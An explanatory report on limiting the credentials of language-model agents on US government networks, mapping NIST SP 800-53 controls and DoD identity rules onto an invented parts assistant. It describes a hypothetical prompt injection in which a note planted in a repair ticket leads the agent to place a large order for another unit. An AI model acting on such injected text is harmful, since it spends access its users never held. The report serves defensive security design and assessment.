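# Least privilege for language-model service accounts and other non-person entities on US government networks

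## What credentials does a language-model application hold, and why do they matter?

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot look up a stock level or send an email. A language-model application is the software that sends text to the model and acts on the output. To be of much use inside an organisation, the application usually needs access to databases, mail systems and ordering systems, which reject requests they cannot authenticate. It must therefore present a credential that proves which account is making the request. That account's rights determine what the application can read or change.

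US government agencies have long given accounts to software, under security rules that limit each account to the access its work needs. When the software uses a language model, its work is harder to specify in advance, and an outsider who can get text to the model may be able to influence what the software does. An agency therefore has to decide whose credentials the application should use, how much access they should allow, and how to enforce that limit and prove that it is enforced.

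### The path of a tool call

The example here is an invented parts assistant for a military maintenance organisation with three units, A, B and C. Staff ask it about repair tickets and spare parts, and it can create purchase requests. The setting is realistic, since the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military, handles roughly 13 billion transactions and is preparing its supply data for AI applications, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026).

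A clerk in unit A asks the assistant whether the pump for ticket 4471 is in stock. The request then takes this path:

1. The application receives the question. It has a record of who is asking, because the clerk signed in.
2. The application assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt contains the developer's instructions, the clerk's question and a list of available tools, with the values that each tool expects.
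3. The model returns text in an agreed format. The text names a tool, "read tickets", and supplies two values, unit A and ticket 4471. Nothing has yet happened in any other system.
4. Application code parses that text, checks that the tool is on the list and composes a real request to the ticket system. Here the code attaches the credential, which it takes from its own configuration or from a protected store of secrets.
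5. The ticket system checks the credential, looks up what the account may do, and returns the ticket or refuses.
6. The application adds the ticket to the prompt and calls the model again. The new output may name another tool (here "read inventory", with the part number from the ticket) or may be the answer, which the application shows to the clerk.

The request in step 4 is a tool call, which is a request the application makes to another system because the model's output specified it. An application is usually called an agent when the model chooses the steps, as it does here. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop, in which the agent may fetch tools and resources for the model several times before it finishes.

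The credential is not used until step 4. The model doesn't need it, and in a sound design never receives it, since anything in a prompt can appear in the output. Replacing the model with a better one therefore doesn't change the application's access, and neither does adding a prompt instruction to look only at unit A. That instruction may change what the model requests, but the ticket system never receives the instruction and will serve any request that the account's rights allow. In this design, the ticket system also receives no information about the clerk, so it bases its decision on the parts assistant's account.

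The Model Context Protocol is a standard way for applications to discover and call outside tools. Its main method of authorization, as Booth and colleagues explain, is OAuth, an established standard for issuing and delivering proofs of access. Both standards set the format of the exchange, but someone at the agency still has to decide what the proof permits.

### Who is asking, and what may they do?

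Step 5 combines three operations that people often confuse. Identification establishes the claimed source of a request, here the parts assistant. Authentication tests that claim, for instance by checking that the sender holds a secret key belonging to the account. Authorization decides whether the account may do what the request asks. Better authentication would not stop the ticket system from releasing a ticket that the person using the parts assistant has no right to see, because such a request can really come from the parts assistant.

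A service account is an account for software rather than a person. The Department of Defense uses a broader term, non-person entity (NPE), for anything non-human that has a digital identity, such as a device, a service or an application. The parts assistant is an NPE that reaches the ticket system through a service account.

The application often authenticates once with its long-lived secret and receives an access token, a short data object that it presents with later requests instead of the secret to prove it has been granted certain access. A token usually carries, or points to, a record of who issued it, which operations it covers and when it expires. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen token until it expires or the issuer cancels it. A token can also be narrower than the account behind it, so designers can grant less than the account's full rights for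 a particular job.

In 2026, NIST had not yet settled how to apply all this to agents. Between 5 February and 2 April, Booth and colleagues sought public comment on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to handle an agent that acts on a user's behalf. They limited the proposed project to agents inside an enterprise, where an organisation has more control over the systems the agents reach, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They also excluded retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. That is a sensible limit for a first project, but an application that only retrieves documents still needs a credential to read them, and that credential can give it access to more documents than it needs.

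### Least privilege and prompt injection

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic statement of the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of privilege less likely. If someone does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder cited the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example of the same principle.

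Least privilege assumes that someone can say what the job requires. A reviewer can work this out for a conventional program, if tediously, by reading the code and listing the requests the program can make and the conditions under which it makes them. A reviewer can find three operations in the parts assistant's code, but which of them the assistant performs, for which unit and in what order, depends on the text the model receives. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

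Some of that text may be hostile. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow instructions its operator or user did not give. It works because the developer's instructions, the clerk's question and the ticket's contents all reach the model as text, and current models cannot fully reliably separate instructions from material they should only read. Suppose someone has typed into the notes on ticket 4471 a sentence telling the assistant to order forty pumps for unit C. The clerk asks an innocent question, the application fetches the ticket, and the model's next output names "create purchase request". The code attaches the service account's credential as usual, and the ordering system accepts the order because the account is valid and has the right permission.

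The application had permission to order pumps for unit C, but neither the clerk nor the person who wrote the note did. It used that permission for someone who lacked it, without anyone stealing a password. Security engineers call this failure the confused deputy problem.

Least privilege would not have stopped the injection, because it does not make the model any harder to mislead. It limits the harm an injection can do once it has succeeded, and Booth and colleagues ask about controls of this kind separately from controls that prevent injections. It also limits the harm from plain mistakes, such as an output that names unit B when the clerk meant unit A.

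Narrowing an assistant's permissions can reduce the possible harm only so far, because the assistant needs some access to do its task. If a supervisor asks it to order one pump for unit A, an injected instruction might change the quantity to forty. A permission that specifies only the operation and the unit would allow the larger order. Blocking it would require another check, such as a quantity cap or human approval.

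### Nine permissions

The parts assistant has three operations (read tickets, read inventory, create purchase request) and serves three units, which makes nine permissions. Its service account holds all nine, far more than its users hold.

| Account | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts assistant's service account | Read tickets, read inventory, create purchase request | The same three | The same three | 9 |
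| Clerk in unit A | Read tickets, read inventory | None | None | 2 |
| Supervisor in unit A | Read tickets, read inventory, create purchase request | None | None | 3 |

When the clerk types a question, the application answers it using a credential with seven permissions that the clerk lacks, including permission to create purchase requests in every unit. The credential has six permissions that the supervisor lacks. The clerk's question about the pump needed only two permissions, one for each tool call. Even those were broader than necessary, since "read tickets in unit A" covers every ticket in the unit and the question concerned one.

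Whether the service account is over-privileged depends on what "the job" means in Saltzer and Schroeder's wording. If it means the whole purpose of the application, the account's owner can reasonably argue that it is not. Provided units B and C have their own clerks and supervisors, the application will use all nine permissions in the ordinary course of business, and removing any of them would stop somebody's legitimate work. If "the job" means the task in hand, in this case answering the clerk's question, the account holds much more than it should.

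The broad reading is easier to administer because it requires only one account, one set of rights and one review. The narrow reading greatly limits what an injected instruction can do, but someone must define finer permissions, the receiving systems must be able to enforce them, and a permission withheld by mistake blocks a user's work. The broad reading was often tolerable for a program with fixed behaviour, because the code kept the clerk's session away from unit C's orders. The parts assistant, as described, has no such code, and the model's output cannot substitute for it.

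### Deployment in the Department of Defense

Two name changes complicate the recent record. President Trump rebranded the Department of Defense as the "Department of War" by executive order in 2025, although an official change requires an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). On 29 September 2026 he signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in executive-branch usage (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). The order gives the new term the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves older documents unaltered (text printed in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*).

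The scope could still change because the order also calls for a proposed statutory definition within 60 days, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The new label so far makes no difference for security purposes. Marine Corps guidance of 23 October keeps the security rules as they were, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took its new name on 13 November.

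The department's main platform for commercial language models is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025. James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, estimated that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before then. On 22 September 2026, he said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use it almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Weekly users cannot outnumber the people who have ever used the platform, so one of the figures must be wrong or count something else. The lower figure is safer because Fortune (2026) had reported the same 1.7 million from the department at the start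 of the month.

The number of agents has grown faster than the number of users. In April 2026 a defense official said that personnel had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). By 26 June CDAO (2026) counted "hundreds of thousands". The highest figure, more than half a million, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated piece sponsored by Google. People used Google's Agent Designer to build the agents.

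These counts show little about what credentials the agents hold. Agent Designer lets people build an agent by describing it in ordinary language, and Google Cloud's examples are modest: drafting meeting papers and award submissions, or breaking a project into a checklist. An agent that only drafts text from what its user pastes in may need no access to any other system. None of the published totals separates such agents from those that call tools, so half a million agents could mean half a million new routes into government data or a small fraction of that. It is still concerning that agents are so easy to build, because a person who can create one without programming may never have had to think about service accounts.

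Agents that more obviously need access are also coming into use. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command is giving agents roles in operating, defending and attacking networks, including work on the Army's part of the department's network. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said on 12 October that all of this work still had a human in the loop, and that the command would give the agents more autonomy as they proved themselves. According to Harper, Mazol said that the department would extend advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks.

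### Authorization to operate

A federal information system needs formal permission before it goes into service. The process uses Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), NIST's catalogue of security controls. The system's owner rates the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The rating determines the control baseline, the set of controls the owner starts with. The owner tailors these controls to the system, implements and documents them, and an assessor tests whether they work. An authorizing official then weighs the remaining risk and, if it is acceptable, signs an authorization to operate. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. For the parts assistant, the authorization documents would have to cover the service account and its nine permissions, mainly under the controls on least privilege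 (AC-6), account management (AC-2) and service identification (IA-9).

NIST is also working on overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular technologies. The project, now named *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, proposes one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. In October 2026, the only drafts on its page were a general concept paper and an outline for predictive systems, so an official assessing an agent still had to rely on the general catalogue.

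The platform's own approval does not limit an application's permissions. Vincent reports that the versions of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil have cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorization for cloud environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That approval concerns where the data is stored and how well the environment protects it. An application could run entirely inside such an environment and still hold a service account with all nine permissions.

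## What do the federal controls require of an account that calls tools?

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is the fifth and current revision of the SP 800-53 catalogue. Each control has a statement of what an organisation must do and a discussion that explains it. Many statements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review an account or which software a rule covers. A control may also have optional enhancements, which are numbered in parentheses, so AC-6(8) is the eighth enhancement to AC-6.

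The wording on accounts and access predates most government use of language models. NIST made a minor update to the catalogue in August 2025 but did not change AC-2, AC-6, IA-2, IA-4, IA-5 or IA-9.

A separate document, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, assigns controls to the low, moderate and high baselines. It leaves many controls and enhancements out of all three. The last column of the table shows which baselines, if any, include each of the controls most relevant to the parts assistant.

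| Control | Requirement | For the parts assistant | NIST baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Appoint account managers; document, approve, monitor and review accounts | Record who manages the service account and its nine permissions | Low, moderate, high |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | Justify each of the nine permissions | Moderate, high |
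| AC-6(1) | Decide who may reach security functions and settings | Keep the service account away from permission and log settings | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(2) | Have administrators use ordinary accounts for ordinary work | An administrator asks about a pump from an ordinary account | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(5) | Restrict privileged accounts to chosen staff or roles | Do not run the assistant from an administrator's account | Moderate, high |
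| AC-6(7) | Review privileges periodically and remove those no longer needed | Include the service account in the review | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(8) | Stop chosen software from running with higher privileges than its user | Hold the assistant to two permissions when the clerk asks | None |
| AC-6(9) | Log the use of privileged functions | Log any change the assistant makes to accounts or security settings | Moderate, high |
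| AC-6(10) | Stop ordinary users from running privileged functions | The clerk cannot change permissions by way of the assistant | Moderate, high |
| IA-2, user identification and authentication | Identify each staff user and link that identity to processes acting for them | Link the clerk to the tool calls made for the clerk | Low, moderate, high |
| IA-4, identifier management | Approve identifiers, give them to the right holder and delay their reuse | Give the assistant an approved account name | Low, moderate, high |
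| IA-5, authenticator management | Issue, protect, renew and revoke passwords, keys and similar proofs | Protect and renew the service account's secret | Low, moderate, high |
| IA-5(7) | Keep unencrypted static secrets out of applications | Keep the secret out of code and stored prompts | None |
| IA-9, service identification and authentication | Identify and authenticate chosen services and applications before they communicate | The assistant proves its own identity to the ticket system | None |

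### Which access is "necessary"?

NIST control AC-6 allows only the access that is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". It applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". The parts assistant is such a process when it looks up a pump for the clerk. The control applies whether a programmer or a model chose the steps.

The discussion under AC-6 adds a looser standard for system processes, which should have no more privilege than the organisation's missions or business functions require. Answering the clerk's question about the pump requires two permissions, while the business function of supplying three units requires all nine. An assessor therefore has grounds to object to the other seven permissions if they see the assistant as a process acting for the clerk, but not if they see it as a system process serving the whole organisation.

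The task standard carries more weight because it comes from the control's statement, which the discussion only explains. This doesn't settle the question, since the service account's owner can reply that the organisation assigned the assistant its own task of serving all three units.

The same discussion advises organisations to consider creating additional processes, roles and accounts where least privilege requires them, which could narrow the dispute. The parts assistant could have one service account for each unit, each with three permissions, and the application could choose the account based on who had signed in. An instruction hidden in a unit A ticket could then no longer produce an order for unit C while the assistant was serving the clerk. Splitting each account into one that can only read and one that can order would reduce the clerk's session to the two permissions it needs.

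### Privileged functions and ordinary ones

Five of the enhancements in the table (1, 2, 5, 9 and 10) concern security functions or privileged accounts, which are roughly administrators' accounts. NIST's examples of security functions include creating accounts, setting permissions, choosing which events to log and managing cryptographic keys.

None of the assistant's nine permissions is of this kind, so its service account can order parts for every unit in the organisation and still count as an ordinary account. These enhancements are worth having because they should keep the assistant from widening its own access or switching off a log. However, they do not reduce the nine permissions, and AC-6(9) would not by itself require a log entry for an order of forty pumps. NIST's list of examples is not exhaustive, so an agency could decide to treat large purchases as privileged.

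AC-6(2) becomes more important if an application works with its user's credentials. An administrator who asked about a pump from an administrator's account would then give the assistant the power to create accounts. The privileged-function rules also apply much more directly to agents that run networks, such as those at Army Cyber Command, whose tasks may include changing security settings. For high-impact systems, AC-6(3) also permits chosen privileged commands over a network only for compelling operational needs, and the security plan must record the reason.

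AC-6(7) does apply to ordinary permissions. It requires a periodic review of whether users still need their privileges, but the organisation chooses which roles or classes of users to review. If the owner forgets to list service accounts, the review may cover only people. Even a review that includes the parts assistant may leave all nine permissions in place, because somebody in the organisation uses each one.

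### The user's rights as a ceiling

AC-6(8) describes the parts assistant's problem almost exactly. NIST says that some software needs elevated privileges to work, and that people who run it may indirectly gain more privilege than they were assigned. The enhancement requires the organisation to prevent this for the software it lists.

If the owner lists the parts assistant, a request from the clerk can use only the clerk's two permissions, and a request from the supervisor only the supervisor's three. The hidden instruction to order pumps for unit C would fail in both cases. The receiving systems could enforce the limit if they received the user's identity, or the application could enforce it before attaching the credential. The check has to run outside the model in either design, because an injected instruction could cause the model to skip it.

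The wording fits business permissions a little awkwardly because it refers to higher and lower privilege levels, as on an operating system where an administrator outranks an ordinary user, whereas the parts assistant has a set of permissions. The comparison is easy here because the service account has all the clerk's permissions and more. When the user and the assistant each have permissions the other lacks, the natural equivalent is to allow only those they share. For example, a supervisor who can also approve orders would not pass that power to an assistant that was never meant to approve anything.

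A limit based on the user's privileges also doesn't work when there is no user. If the assistant checked for low stock every night, the owner would have no user's privileges to compare with the assistant's under AC-6(8), and would have to apply AC-6 by deciding which privileges the nightly job needs.

### Opening, reviewing and closing the account

AC-2 covers service accounts by name. The organisation must decide which types of account to allow, appoint account managers, specify the access each account has, and require approval before anyone creates one. It must also monitor how people and programs use the accounts, and review them at an interval it sets. For the parts assistant, this should produce a written entry with a manager, an approver and nine permissions. An assessor needs that entry to tell whether the account's access has grown since it was approved. But AC-2 sets no upper limit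 on access, so an accurate record of an account with too much access still satisfies it.

AC-2 also requires the organisation to notify account managers when an account is no longer required, when users leave or transfer, and when an individual's use of the system or need to know changes. Most of these events happen to people. An assistant's access needs are more likely to change because a developer adds or removes a tool or opens the application to another unit. AC-2 doesn't list such changes, but it leaves the agency to write its own procedures for modifying accounts, and those could cover changes to an application's tools.

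For moderate- and high-impact systems, AC-2(3) requires the organisation to disable accounts that have expired, violated policy, lost their association with a user or individual, or been inactive for a set period. Inactivity is a poor test for software, because an application that queries the ticket system every night looks active even if everyone stopped reading its results a year ago. Association with a person is a better test, provided someone recorded whose account it was.

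The high baseline also includes monitoring for atypical use, under AC-2(12). NIST's examples are access at odd times of day or from places that do not match an individual's normal pattern. An order caused by an injected instruction would come from the usual server during working hours, so a monitor built on those examples would miss it. The agency would have to define atypical use in business terms, such as an order ten times the normal size.

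Two further enhancements come closer to granting access for one task at a time. AC-2(6) covers privileges that change while a system is running, for example when a user's assignment changes. AC-2(8) covers accounts that a system creates and deactivates automatically. An agency could use them to give the assistant access to unit A only while it was serving someone in unit A, but neither enhancement is in any baseline.

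### The clerk's identity and the assistant's

IA-2 requires an organisation to uniquely identify and authenticate its employees and people with equivalent status, such as contractors, and to associate each person's identity with processes acting on their behalf. Because IA-2 is in all three baselines, an assessor has reason to ask any agency how it connects an agent's actions to the person who asked for them.

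It is less clear how far the connection has to extend. The parts assistant has a record of the clerk's sign-in and can log the clerk's name beside each tool call, but the ticket system receives only the service account's identity. An assessor would therefore find the association that IA-2 requires in the parts assistant but not in the ticket system. IA-2 does not explicitly require one system to pass a user's identity to the next. Its discussion adds only that organisations may require individual identification where they need detailed accountability.

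The high baseline includes IA-2(5), which requires people to authenticate individually before they access a shared account. The assistant's service account is arguably shared, since everyone's requests go through it. The clerk's sign-in would satisfy IA-2(5), but the tool call would still go out with nine permissions.

The assistant gets its own identity under IA-9 rather than IA-2, because it is an application and not an employee. IA-9 requires the organisation to identify and authenticate the services and applications it lists before they communicate with users, devices or other software. NIST's examples include an application that queries a database, which is close to what the parts assistant does.

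Even without IA-9, the ticket system will normally require a credential, because AC-3, on access enforcement, is in every baseline. But the programs that call it need not be uniquely identified. If the parts assistant and a scheduling program shared one account, the ticket system could not tell them apart, and an administrator could not cut off one without the other. At moderate impact, IA-3 requires the organisation to authenticate the devices it lists. An agency could therefore authenticate a server, leave the programs on it indistinguishable, and still meet the moderate baseline.

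Like any authentication control, IA-9 does not limit what the application may do afterwards.

### Names and secrets

IA-4 and IA-5 cover services as well as individuals, groups, roles and devices, so they apply to the assistant. Under IA-4, someone with authority approves the account name, the organisation assigns it to the intended service, and nobody reuses it for a set period. This delay helps when a new assistant replaces an old one. If the new assistant took the old name, it could inherit permissions that somebody forgot to remove, and the two programs' log entries would be hard to tell apart.

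IA-5 covers authenticators, the catalogue's word for passwords, certificates and other things that prove an identity. The organisation must check that it gives each authenticator to the right service, replace default authenticators before first use, renew all authenticators at intervals and protect them from disclosure. It also needs a procedure for revoking lost or stolen authenticators.

For moderate- and high-impact systems, IA-5(6) bases the protection a secret requires on the information it gives access to. An account with broad access therefore needs stronger protection. If unit C's tickets are more sensitive than the rest, a single secret for all three units needs protection suited to unit C, even when the assistant is only answering questions about unit A.

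IA-5(7) bars unencrypted static secrets from applications and other stored files, such as scripts. A stored prompt would presumably count too, and it is a worse place for a password than ordinary code because the model may repeat the password. IA-5(7) is in no baseline, but this matters less because the basic control, IA-5, already requires protection from unauthorised disclosure. A readable password in a program's code will usually fail that requirement.

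NIST added another relevant control, IA-13, in a 2023 release. It concerns the identity providers and authorization servers that issue access tokens, and covers non-person entities as well as users. NIST's baseline tables predate IA-13 and end at IA-12.

### Meeting a baseline without AC-6(8) or IA-9

Suppose the owner rates the parts assistant as moderate impact and adopts NIST's moderate baseline with no additions. The service account has a manager, an approval and an accurate record, as AC-2 requires. The three receiving systems enforce what it can do. The owner justifies all nine permissions under AC-6 by pointing to the business function, and the annual review confirms that people use them. The clerk signs in under IA-2, and the secret is kept in a protected store. An assessor could pass all of these controls even though a line of text in ticket 4471 could still produce an order for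 unit C.

The baseline has no separate test of whether the assistant exceeds its user's rights or proves its own identity, because it omits the controls that would require those tests, AC-6(8) and IA-9. A strict assessor might still object under AC-6 and insist on measuring the assistant's privileges against the clerk's task.

The low baseline is weaker still because it omits AC-6. AC-3 requires a low-impact assistant's ticket system to enforce the approved permissions, but no access control in that baseline directly requires anyone to keep those permissions to a minimum.

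NIST intends a baseline to be a starting point. Organisations decide for themselves whether they need controls that are in no baseline, and NIST encourages them to add controls where a risk assessment shows a specific threat. Prompt injection is such a threat, and an owner who takes it seriously has a good case for adding both controls. However, the incentive to add them is weak. An owner who replaces a baseline control with another measure must explain in writing why the original was impractical and how the substitute gives similar protection, but no comparable duty applies to an owner who never adds AC-6(8).

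Adding the controls mostly means filling in their blanks. For AC-6(8), the owner lists the parts assistant as software the control covers. For IA-9, the owner lists the assistant and the systems it calls. These choices become part of the controls and go into the system's security plan, which gives an assessor something definite to test. One test would be to sign in as the clerk, put an instruction to create a purchase request into a ticket, and see whether the request goes through. The assessor should also bypass the model and send the tool call directly from the application's code, because if the model happens not to follow the instruction, the first test can pass even though the limit is missing.

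NIST also suggests grouping controls into capabilities, since a single control seldom achieves a security goal alone. For the parts assistant, a useful capability would be preventing users from doing anything through the assistant that they could not do directly. It would draw on IA-2 to identify the user, IA-9 to identify the assistant, AC-6(8) to limit the assistant's privileges to the user's, and AC-3 to enforce that limit. Assessing these controls together would expose failures that separate assessments can miss, such as an application that records a clerk's identity but never uses it to limit what the assistant can do.

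### National security systems

National security systems, which include those that handle classified information, take their starting controls from Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSI 1253). Its controls come from the SP 800-53 catalogue, so the wording of AC-6(8) and IA-9 is the same, but the selection differs. CNSSI 1253 has separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, each with its own controls, whereas NIST's method normally uses the highest of the three ratings to set a single baseline.

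The "none" entries in the table therefore do not carry over to national security systems. The owner of such a system has to look up AC-6(8) and IA-9 in the instruction's own tables, under the ratings that apply to that system. The Department of Defense has generally used CNSSI 1253 for its unclassified systems too, so a military owner of the parts assistant would probably also start with those tables. The department's rules on identity for software apply in addition to the controls selected this way.

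### Does the existing text already cover agents?

The text of NIST's control catalogue gives good support for the view that its controls cover agents driven by language models. NIST wrote the catalogue to be largely neutral about technology, and cautions that where a control mentions a specific technology, the protection needed may go beyond that control. AC-6 covers processes acting for users, AC-2 covers service accounts and IA-9 covers applications. None of these controls depends on how software arrives at its next request, so an agency can't sensibly claim that its agent falls outside them because a model drives it.

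AC-6 does not specify how much access the agency should grant. It has no blank for defining the task and no method for working out what access a task needs. For a conventional program, the agency can work this out by reading the code, but the parts assistant's code shows only an upper limit of nine permissions.

Suppose unit A has no pumps left and the model requests a tool call to check unit B's inventory. That access looks necessary for the business function, since the organisation wants a spare pump. It is excessive given the clerk's own rights, because the clerk cannot read unit B's inventory. Whether it is necessary to answer the clerk's question depends on whether "in stock" meant at unit A or anywhere. AC-6 does not specify which of these standards to apply.

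AC-6 was already this vague for human staff, whose steps nobody lists in advance either, so agencies grant them access by role. The clerk may read every ticket in unit A but will need only some of them. This excess access is usually tolerable because a clerk who reads a note about forty pumps for another unit can see that it is irrelevant to the question, and is accountable for acting on it. The model may not see that the note is irrelevant, and it cannot be held accountable. Excess access is therefore riskier in an agent's account, and riskier still when the account serves three units at once.

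The text covers agents but leaves open the question that matters most for them. AC-6(8) partly answers it without requiring anyone to predict the model's behaviour, because the agency already knows who has signed in and what that person may do. When the clerk asks about the pump, the limit falls from nine permissions to the two needed to answer. When the supervisor asks the same question, it falls to three, and the extra permission would allow a hidden instruction to trigger orders of pumps for unit A.

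To narrow access further, an agency has to define the tasks itself. Its security plan could list the kinds of request the assistant handles and the access allowed for each, so that a stock question gets only read access, whoever asks it. AC-6 permits such a list but does not clearly require one.

### NIST's planned overlay for agents

An overlay could fill some of these gaps. It can select controls from anywhere in the catalogue, set the values they leave blank and rewrite their guidance for a particular technology. An overlay for agents could therefore include AC-6(8) and IA-9 and explain what "necessary" means when a model chooses the steps. In October 2026, NIST renamed its overlay project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS to match the "Super Intelligence" order.

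The parts assistant would count as an agent under the project's description. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems as able to decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. According to ExecutiveGov, one example in the project's concept paper is a workplace assistant that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows.

NIST's work on the overlays has been slow. It first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned five reports: an overview, then overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and finally agents. It expected to issue drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June), and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. Neither draft was on the project page when NIST updated it on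 20 October 2026. Because the agent overlay comes last, a 2027 finish looks optimistic.

The January outline concerns predictive systems, but its entry for AC-6 applies least privilege to non-human identities and gives AI agents as an example. It suggests that organisations consider unique, non-shared identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents, and that they restrict service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST proposes to change only the discussion of AC-6, not the requirement, which supports the view that the existing wording already covers agents.

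The outline calls for the minimum access needed for the "assigned functions" of the whole system, but it does not settle which access is necessary. This is close to the business-function standard that lets the parts assistant keep all nine permissions. NIST expects a system to need different access as it moves from training to deployment and maintenance, but does not discuss access that changes between one user's question and the next.

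The outline's proposed controls also omit AC-6(8) and the entire identification and authentication family, including IA-9. These omissions show little, because NIST calls the list incomplete and agents will have a separate list. Leaving out IA-9 is still odd, because the advice to give each service a unique identity is very nearly what IA-9 requires.

NIST also assumes that an organisation using the overlays has rated its AI system as moderate impact and has already implemented the moderate baseline. This keeps the overlays short because they need not repeat ordinary security controls. NIST invited other approaches and said it would revisit the assumption. If NIST keeps the assumption for the agent overlay, it will have to add AC-6(8), IA-9 and IA-5(7) explicitly, because a moderate-impact system can lack all three. An agency with a low-impact assistant would have to add more controls before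 the overlay fitted its system.

NIST states that using the overlays will be optional. An authorizing official deciding on an agent now can ask the owner to add AC-6(8) and IA-9 from the existing catalogue, and make approval conditional on it.

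## How does the Department of Defense identify and credential software?

A military owner who adds IA-9 to the parts assistant's controls can use an existing system to prove the assistant's identity. The Department of Defense set up its public key infrastructure (PKI), which issues digital certificates, in 1998. By 2020 the PKI served about 4.5 million users and "multitudes of devices", according to the department's *Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Strategy* (2020). The strategy gives no figure for devices, and much of the department's other guidance also focuses more on people.

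The *DoD Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Reference Design* (2020) is the most detailed public account of how the Department of Defense applies ICAM to software. ICAM is the department's umbrella term for establishing identities, issuing credentials and deciding access. The design describes how the parts should fit together but does not mandate particular technologies or procedures. Binding policy comes from three instructions: 8520.02 on PKI, 8520.03 on authentication and 8520.04 on access management. The Department of War's online policy library still listed all four documents in July 2026.

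An owner has to read these documents together because they date from different years. The design cites a 2017 text of 8520.03, which the department has since replaced. The current texts of 8520.02 and 8520.03 date from 18 and 19 May 2023, according to the Department of Defense's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) for Unclassified & Secret DoD Networks* (2025). That memorandum replaced section 3.3 of 8520.03 and modified section 3.5. The department committed to adding the main changes to the instruction by 24 October 2026, so an owner should check for a reissued text.

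### Sponsors, identifiers and attributes

The design defines non-person entities to include processes as well as devices and systems. One of its examples is a process that a system starts for a specific purpose and that may last only a short time, "including artificial intelligence tools". The department wrote this in June 2020, before it had today's kind of agents, but the description fits an agent that an application starts to answer one question. The parts assistant runs permanently, so it fits better among the design's long-lived applications and services.

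An example in a reference design has less authority than a policy on AI agents, and the design gives no separate rules for AI tools. The Department of War's *DoW ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (August 2026) covers "non-human entities, such as applications and services" but doesn't name agents either. An owner can reasonably treat an agent as a non-person entity under both documents, but neither defines where one agent ends and another begins.

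Under the Department of Defense's reference design, every non-person entity needs a sponsor, and responsibility for the entity's behaviour must lead to a person or an organisation, directly or through a chain of sponsors. The sponsor starts the registration, vouches for the entity when it needs a certificate, and reports when it goes out of service. A non-person entity can sponsor another. If the parts assistant started a helper agent to search supplier catalogues, the assistant could sponsor the helper, and the assistant's own sponsor would answer for both.

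Having a sponsor works well for finding someone to call when something goes wrong, but less well as a control, because the parts assistant's sponsor answers for choices that nobody can predict from the assistant's code.

The entity also needs an identifier that is unique wherever it operates. A parts assistant that calls only its own organisation's systems needs a locally unique name. If it also sends orders to the Defense Logistics Agency, the name must be unique across the department.

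Attributes are facts recorded against the identifier. Under the design, a service's attributes should include its approval to operate and its continuing security status. A short-lived process's attributes should include the system that created it and a unique identifier for each instance. Attributes should also include the sponsor's identity and ordinary technical details, such as the host name and network address.

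### From registration to the first tool call

Suppose the maintenance organisation's logistics officer sponsors the parts assistant. Under the design, with some standard details of certificate use filled in, the process would run as follows:

1. The officer requests an identifier from an entity data repository, which is a register of identifiers and attributes. The repository generates one.
2. The officer's staff configure the assistant with the identifier and enter its attributes, including its sponsor and its authorization to operate.
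3. The assistant's server creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the department's PKI with a request for a certificate.
4. The PKI verifies the sponsor's identity and confirms that the assistant may have a certificate. It then issues a signed certificate that ties the public key to the assistant's identifier, and registers the certificate with the repository.
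5. The owners of the ticket, inventory and ordering systems each decide what the assistant may do. Between them they grant the nine permissions.
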